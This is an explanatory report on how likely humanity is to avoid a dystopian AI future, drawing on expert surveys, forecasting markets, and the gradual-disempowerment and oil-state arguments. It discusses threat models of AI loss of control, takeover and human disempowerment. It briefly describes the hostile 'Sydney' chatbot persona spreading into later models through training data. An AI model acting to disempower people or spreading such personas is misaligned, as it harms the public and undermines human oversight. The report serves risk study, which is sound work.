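# How likely humanity is to avoid a dystopian future shaped by AI, and why a good outcome is not automatic

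## What a dystopian AI future means and what escaping it would take

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did. It could make most people richer and freer than any earlier generation, or leave them poor, watched or powerless, with no way to recover. Economists, philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers have tried to work out how likely people are to avoid the bad outcomes, and how much it would help if companies and governments acted together.

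### Transformative AI

The usual term for AI on this scale is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added more specific descriptions, any one of which is enough for AI to count as transformative. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that transforms the world. They might be able to do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, for about what human workers cost. Or a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the transition. None of this requires a machine that is conscious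 or can do everything a person can. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. To qualify, AI would have to change the world about as much as the entire shift from farm villages to factory cities did, which is far more than the smartphone has.

AI has not yet changed society that much, but by late 2026 it was strong and improving fast. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, which he found working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later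 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Also on 20 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. Recent models can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). AI also speeds up its own development, and researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.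 METR estimates that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

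### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023), was an early attempt to sort the possible outcomes. If progress in AI stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle", in which AI, like nuclear power, thrills people at first and then mostly disappoints them. If progress continues and civilisation remains recognisable to people today, the result is either "Futurama", in which AI on the whole does a great deal of good, or "AI-Dystopia". If civilisation becomes unrecognisable, AI systems have become something like a new species. In "Singularia" they look after people like kindly gods, and in "Paperclipalypse" they wipe people out, perhaps only as a by-product of some other goal.

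Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities and thought the real future might be a mixture of their scenarios. After the results of November 2026, it is hard to believe that AI will fizzle for technical reasons, but they also asked whether it could fizzle by political fiat, and that remains possible. Their scheme also has no obvious place for a future in which AI systems run the world and keep people alive without treating them well.

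Its most useful feature is the pairing of Futurama with AI-Dystopia, because the two rest on similar technical assumptions. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use AI for surveillance on a much greater scale, a tiny elite gets rich while masses of people lose their jobs, and existing inequalities become entrenched. If the same machines can lead to either future, better engineering alone cannot determine which one people get. Aaronson and Barak also think that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about whether industrial civilisation is a triumph over poverty or a source of inequality.

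### Extinction and the lasting bad futures

A dystopian outcome is a lasting future in which most people are much worse off, or have much less freedom or say in how they live, than was realistically possible with the same technology under better arrangements. The comparison is with a realistic alternative because every future would count as a dystopia if compared with the best one imaginable. By this definition, a population could eat better and live longer than people do in 2026 and still be in a dystopia if it had lost all say in how it lived.

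The word "lasting" matters as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes, which harm about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, from existential risks, which don't allow recovery. The Black Death, for example, killed a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. The paper counts human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. It makes sense to count extinction separately from the other two, because the survivors of a dystopia still have lives that can go better or worse. Also, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction, such as giving one trusted authority control of all advanced AI, might raise the risk of tyranny.

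The futures in which people survive come in roughly four kinds, and they overlap.

One dystopian future is rule by a few. Suppose a handful of companies run the AI systems that every country's banks, hospitals and armies depend on. A parliament passes a law the companies dislike, they threaten to withdraw the service, and the parliament repeals the law within a week. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes an ending close to this, in which not even governments can challenge the firms. The few could equally be generals or a ruling party. Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and at the AI company OpenAI, writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026) that control of humanity by a small unelected group, or by AI, is not a good future even if people are materially well off.

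Pervasive surveillance and repression could come with or without such a clique. If a schoolteacher signed a petition, an automated tax office could open an audit and software could read ten years of the teacher's messages by evening, with no clerk involved who might lose the file out of pity. Barak worries about this kind of office, staffed by AI systems that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle when told to go after a government's opponents. In AI-Dystopia, too, people have lost one of their main tools against oppression, the ability of humans to refuse orders or quietly subvert them.

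Another possible dystopia is mass poverty beside great wealth. An accountant loses a job to software, retrains, and loses the next one, and the accountant's children never find work. Families who owned shares in AI companies at the right moment are still rich two generations later. People call this a "permanent underclass", and many economists doubt that it is plausible. Barak thinks it could not last in a working democracy, because voters in that much pain would force the government to act. That argument is reasonable, but it makes most people's prosperity depend on their keeping political power.

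Gradual disempowerment does not require a malicious actor. People slowly lose influence because the economy, the state and culture no longer depend on them. Elections continue and the shops are full, but each year a minister signs a budget that no human has read in full. A large majority that wants to change course cannot do so, because nobody depends on its work, its taxes or its consent.

### Routes into trouble

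These four are places where the world might end up. The list in Barak's essay is mostly about how it might get there. (The 2030 of the title is loose; Barak allows for 2035 or 2040.) It has five families of scenario, which can occur together:

- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- AI systems disempower or harm people against everyone's wishes, which is loss of control;
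- a few people take over a democratic country, through extreme wealth or by turning it authoritarian;
- authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones;
- a "hot mess", in which no single event is to blame.

If things go badly, Barak guesses that the result will be the hot mess, comparable to the First World War, which no party intended as a four-year global conflict. In Barak's sketch, voters blame AI for job losses and the building of data centres slows. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies keep it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack of moderate size, and the US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and the security services. China begins a secret programme. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. None of these steps is outlandish, but such a long chain is unlikely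 to happen exactly as described, and Barak offers it only as a rough outline.

The essay is most helpful in explaining why the remedies conflict. Restricting who may use the best models could help keep them from terrorists, but it could also help a small group take control, which is a reason to spread them widely. Barak leans towards wide access with monitoring, and thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good. Barak's employer makes money by deploying such models, which readers may want to keep in mind.

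### Two levels of escape

Escape can mean avoiding every lasting bad state, which covers extinction and all four of the dystopias above. A more demanding definition also requires reaching a good future, in which most people are free and well off and can still correct their mistakes. Someone who sees an 80% chance of avoiding every lasting bad state, and a 50% chance of a good future if that happens, should multiply the two and put the overall chance of a good future at 40%.

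In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, which means the quality of the future after that. He puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future of a surviving humanity to be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would raise the future's expected value by 2% of the best feasible future's value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

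The ratio depends heavily on the 10%. A person who thinks a free and comfortable world already has most of what matters might use 80% instead, which makes each gain 16% and removes the difference. MacAskill's standard is very high and covers how people settle space and what rights they give digital beings, so a future could be wonderful by present standards and still score badly. He admits that improving the future may be harder than saving it, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. His own 80% is not an estimate of the chance of avoiding dystopia, because he counts the concentration of power in human hands under Flourishing.

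He does offer a target that people could share even if they disagree about utopia. That target, "viatopia", is a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can thrive, and people make the big decisions thoughtfully, with many futures still open to them.

### Why people who agree can still fail

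Most people would presumably prefer any of the good futures to any of the bad ones. That does not guarantee them one.

Suppose all the shopkeepers in a town would like Sundays off. If one of them closes alone, the customers go to the others. So all of them open, sell about as much in seven days as they would have sold in six, and lose their day of rest. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off than they need be. One way out is coordination, where each party limits what it does on the understanding that the others will too. The shopkeepers could agree to close on Sundays. Each could gain by breaking the agreement, but the others would easily see that the shop was open. AI companies that would like to go slower may be in much the same position, except that cheating would be harder to detect, because nobody can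 tell what is happening in a data centre by looking at it from outside.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A household that burns wet wood saves money, but its neighbours breathe the smoke. Barak gives an example from software, where a security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Similarly, a company that skips a month of safety tests saves a month, while much of the risk falls on people who never bought the product. Companies could agree among themselves and still leave those people bearing the risk.

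Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. For example, if a block of flats gives one owner sole use of the garden and requires a unanimous vote to change its rules, that owner can block any change. The other owners could still sell and move, but nobody could move away from a world government. Past tyrannies needed soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refused to go on. A regime with obedient machines would face less risk of this. Grey and Segerie also describe a less obvious kind, the lock-in of values, in which the moral and political views of one period become fixed before people have had time to outgrow them.

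Coordination will not solve every problem here. It helps people who would gladly stop competing if their rivals did too, and a would-be dictator is not one of them. Coordination can also do harm. Barak points out that very intrusive checks on a pause in AI development could concentrate power, and that a pause might entrench the companies now in the lead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had already tested a bomb.

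### What can count as evidence

Nobody has watched a civilisation go through this transition, so there is no known success rate and all the evidence is indirect. We can't find one by trial and error either because, as Grey and Segerie note, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time.

Forecasts are the most obvious kind. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that experts mostly answer surveys about AI without much thought, but careful forecasters go wrong too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours on this measure, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. The margin of error on METR's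 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even current capabilities were hard to measure.

Arguments and scenarios can show that a route exists, but not how likely the world is to take it. One of CFG's five scenarios had AI progress levelling off by late 2026, which did not happen, but the set can still be used as CFG intended, to test policies against different futures. Mathematical models of a race between developers give exact results, but those results depend on the assumptions built into them. Experiments on cooperation show how real people behave when the stakes are a few dollars. The stakes were high enough with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, but there are few such cases and the technologies differ from AI. Figures on political division, inequality and international tension help show how well placed countries were to act together before AI had most of its effect on them. The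 most direct evidence is the record of companies and governments trying to restrain AI itself, but it covers only a few years, and the companies decide how much of it outsiders see.

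## Expert surveys and forecasts of how AI will turn out

Several research groups have asked AI researchers and skilled forecasters to estimate the probability of different outcomes from AI. Hardly any of the questions are about dystopia itself. Most are about human extinction, sometimes combined with permanent disempowerment, or about a catastrophe that kills at least a specified number of people, so the answers cover only part of what could go wrong.

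### What AI researchers answered in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts reached by email 18,459 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which include two sets of figures that people often confuse.

In one question, 2,704 people estimated how advanced AI would affect humanity in the long run. They had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures, with one person in ten giving at least 25%. About 68% of respondents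 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The other questions were directly about extinction or something close to it. AI Impacts wrote three versions, and each person saw only one.

| What the question asked for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
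| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of a dystopia. The extinction questions combine extinction and disempowerment in one answer, and a respondent who expected an AI-run police state might have counted it as "extremely bad" or as something milder. In a separate question, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening inequality. But respondents may have been concerned about a scenario because they thought it was likely or because it would be terrible, and their answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

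Wording also affects the answers a great deal. In the table, disaster through loss of control is rated more likely than disaster from AI by any route, which is incoherent because the second includes the first. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably arose because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. Wording affected answers about dates too. When researchers had to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, their answers averaged 17 years away. Among those who had to give probabilities for fixed years instead, the average was 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events.

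The survey could also be biased because 85% of the people invited did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took the perspective of people who expect doom (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried the field was. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping its invitation vague and offering $50, and it found no sign of a large bias where it checked. In a similar survey from 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and were cited less by other researchers.

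Self-selection can be much stronger than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the first row of the table. The AI Impacts survey is less affected by self-selection and is good evidence that a typical AI researcher in 2023 did not dismiss the danger, though it does little to show that the danger was 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

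The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* appeared in 2025 but uses the same answers from 2023, and opinion may have moved since then. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers 111 national security professionals, most of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI.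 The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, supported that survey.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a three-year project that provides the best recent figures. For this project, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

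The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

- If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.
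- If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures were 5% and 10%.

By late 2026 AI was already doing more than assisting in mathematics and programming, so the slow scenario looks out of date. The rapid scenario may still be too fast, because it also requires very good robots.

The panel's question about democracy is more relevant to dystopia, since a disaster on that scale could kill 800 million people without leading to one, and a dystopia might not kill anyone. Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two of the eight would turn authoritarian by 2040. That is a high chance for an event that would put hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian rule, though countries have recovered from dictatorship before, and the question did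 not cover whether these would.

In April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These figures are shares of respondents, not the probability of a good future. Forecasters also expected AI to bring large gains in health and wealth but hardly any in life satisfaction, which some attributed to the wealth not being broadly shared (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

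Another group of experts gave much more alarming answers in a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing what the others said (Noetel, 2026, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The 272 participants judged each of 24 kinds of risk more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if developers carry on as they are (Scribner, 2026, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*). When they assumed some countermeasures, they expected less severe harm but still put the chances above 10% (Axios, 2026, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*).

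Much of the difference comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. The Delphi study counted events causing at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as intangible harm to civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. That figure covers harm from any AI cause, yet it is lower than the Delphi experts' figure for a single one of their 24 risks. Both groups can't be right unless the intangible harm accounts for the gap.

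### Superforecasters and specialists

AI risk experts know more about AI than superforecasters do, but many of them chose the subject because it already worried them. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, though mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. It is not obvious which group to trust about an unprecedented event decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical of it, to work out why they disagreed. After long discussion, the concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12% (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an almost total and permanent collapse of population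 or the economy, which excludes a stable dictatorship over billions of people.

The two camps have since moved much closer on how much AI will matter. The panel uses a scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also gave a higher chance than the experts, 70%, of a $100 billion or 50-death event by 2050. The superforecasters have the better general record, so their move towards the experts is some reason to take the experts seriously, although it concerns AI's importance and is little evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

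### Forecasts of the five worlds

Several public forecasts cover Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, one of which is called AI-Dystopia. The forecasting site Metaculus combines probability estimates from volunteers. Its question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is about the situation in 2050 and had 230 forecasters in July 2025. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has had two markets on the same worlds, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?* Both run until 2150.

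| World | Metaculus | Manifold, first market | Manifold, second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

By October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AI-Dystopia was 26.3%. Its relative likelihood compared with Futurama, the good outcome, is of interest because the two scenarios rest on much the same technology. Metaculus forecasters thought the two about equally likely, while bettors on Manifold thought Futurama four times as likely as AI-Dystopia.

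Relying on any of these numbers would be unwise. The two Manifold markets cover the same five worlds, yet one puts Paperclipalypse at 7% and the other at 30%. On Metaculus, 142 forecasters put only 2% on human extinction within five years of artificial general intelligence (will_aldred, 2024, in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*). That question has a shorter window and a stricter definition, but these differences probably do not explain the whole gap. Nobody will collect on a bet that pays out in 2150, and the second market's creator admits that it is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. Aaronson and Barak point out that humanity could shift from one world to another, so AI-Dystopia in 2050 need not be permanent.

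### One insider's 10%

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), citing a BBC report, gives the figure as more than 10%, while ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) gives it as 10%. Other well-known researchers supported the warning, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also quotes Christiano as expecting people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without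 better alignment, and says he thinks most people could die as a result.

Hubinger's estimate is far higher than the panel's. The median expert on the panel gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even if AI progress was rapid. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance that everyone would die in less than half that time.

A number like this is evidence of what a well-informed person believes. Somebody inside a frontier developer may have seen models and test results that outsiders have not, so their estimate is worth considering. But there is no accepted method for turning those observations into a figure of 10%, and equally eminent people give very different figures. Scribner lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They also do not all mean the same thing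 by doom. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, says 10% to 20% and calls all such estimates gut feelings. News coverage also favours alarming figures, because a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% is less newsworthy.

Events will not quickly show which forecasts of extinction are more accurate. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so if humanity survives, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1. Checking whether someone's 10% forecasts come true a tenth of the time requires dozens of such forecasts with known outcomes, and extinction can happen at most once.

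### Multiplying the chances

The chance of avoiding every bad outcome depends on how the outcomes are related, as well as on the chance of avoiding each one. Suppose there are four bad outcomes, each with an 80% chance of being avoided. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they always occur together, the chance is 80%. If no two can occur together, their 20% risks add up to 80%, leaving a 20% chance of avoiding them all. The same four estimates are therefore consistent with any overall chance from 20% to 80%.

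A working agreement between the United States and China might reduce several risks at once, which would raise the chance of avoiding all the dangers above 41%. But the chance falls below 41% if avoiding one danger tends to bring on another, as when central control of AI, meant to prevent other harms, might lead to tyranny.

Multiplying probabilities can also make the future look hopeless just because the list of dangers is long. An 80% chance of avoiding each of ten dangers becomes an 11% chance of avoiding them all, even if half of the ten are duplicates under new names. In the Delphi study, for example, 24 risks at 5% each would leave a 29% chance of avoiding them all if they were independent, and 95% if they always occurred together. They can't be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 120%.

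Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. If an AI takeover needs five steps, each with a 50% chance, multiplying them gives about 3%. That figure is much too low if each step makes the next more likely, or if AI could take over by some other route. Forecasters can avoid both errors by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and by asking what the list leaves out, though the result still depends on judgment.

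### The record on AI progress

Forecasters' track record on how fast AI improves is not very good, and the best-known errors underestimated the pace. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, arrived after three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did somewhat better. In 2025 they gave a 20% chance that AI would help solve a problem of this kind by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). That was not a blunder, since events with a 20% chance do happen. But the experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

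In spring 2026 the panel also forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

If experts tend to underestimate how fast AI will progress, their overall estimates of risk are probably too low, because they themselves think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. The same error would make them underrate the benefits of AI.

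### Forecasts that people can change

An estimate of how dangerous AI is may lead people to make it less dangerous, so it matters whether the estimate already accounts for that response. The AI Impacts survey left each respondent to decide whether to account for it. The Harvard survey asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which excludes much of that response and may be one reason its average was so high.

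In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Because these low estimates assume new rules, using them to argue that no rules are needed would be circular. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey round closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already out.

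In November 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future centre collected more than 150 essays from experts on how AI would change life by 2040. One contributor gave the most explicit estimate of how much human effort could change the outcome. In this contributor's view, dystopia could arise if powerful companies and authoritarian states control extremely powerful AI, or if everyone has unrestricted access to it and the misuse becomes unmanageable. The contributor put the chance of ending up in one of these futures above 95% without a concerted effort far beyond anything seen so far, but thought it could fall as low as 10% if societies spent even a tenth as much on renewing democracy as they do on advancing AI, and also worked on safety, regulation and international agreements.

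These figures are one person's estimates, made without a calculation by an advocate of the democratic reforms in question, and the 10% is a best case. But the essay separates how dangerous the present course is from how much people could do about it, which most surveys combine. Someone who accepted both figures would put the chance of a dystopian 2040 at about 53% if they thought the effort had an even chance of happening, and at about 87% if they gave it a one-in-ten chance. The essay does not estimate how likely the effort is.

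## Arguments that a good outcome will not come by itself

Surveys record how likely people think a bad future is, but seldom their reasons. Several writers have tried to explain how ordinary competition could produce a bad future even if no machine rebels and nobody tries to seize power. Critics reply that people usually correct such problems as they appear, or that nobody can steer technology anyway.

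### Institutions that no longer need people

A supermarket stocks food that people like because they pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody pays them to work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, the state and culture:

1. These institutions serve people fairly well. That is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without human work and thought.
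2. AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. As the institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the institutions drift away from what people want.
4. Drift in one institution makes the others worse, so people can't count on one to correct another.
5. People will therefore probably lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and may never get it back.

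The US economy is mostly people making things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people the harder work around them. If AI can do the harder work too, most money will stop reaching households as wages. In the milder version, people live well on dividends or state payments but direct a shrinking share of what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. This could happen without any company wanting it, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals.

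States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday obedience. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them, and even a totalitarian government has to avoid alienating its police, who might stand aside during a coup. AI could generate the revenue and do much of the policing. Politicians might come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

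Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because language models could easily reproduce it.

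Using one institution to fix another can backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state far more than the state depended on them. Making each AI system obey its designers would not solve this, since every system could do its own job properly while society as a whole drifted away from human interests. Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

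The best reply is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises these scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the decline, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour can make depositors empty a sound bank, and fear of AI could overturn a country's politics long before AI has taken most of its jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that the drift will be smooth, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects serious conflict, which could go either way. The outcome seems to depend mainly on timing. Strikes and votes work best while employers and governments still need the people who strike and vote, so opposition that arrives late may have little to bargain with.

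*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it. A town that relies on a single private water company still has some control over its water if the council can buy back the pipes, so dependence alone is not disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case that human influence would shrink than that people could never recover it.

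### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* makes a narrower version of the argument and offers some evidence for it. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people earn them money, and people can threaten their hold on power. On this view, AI able to replace human labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second, so the powerful would stop investing in everyone else. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that went into the series, stresses that the main worry is the loss of this incentive, more than inequality between rich and poor.

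States that rely on oil or minerals already have an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work, and many treat those citizens badly. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But some resource-rich states treat their citizens well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Yet child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman's, to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine expect such threats to offer citizens little protection in future, because AI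 surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless.

Norway is the other exception. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Masi and Ricciuti, whom the series cites, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not.

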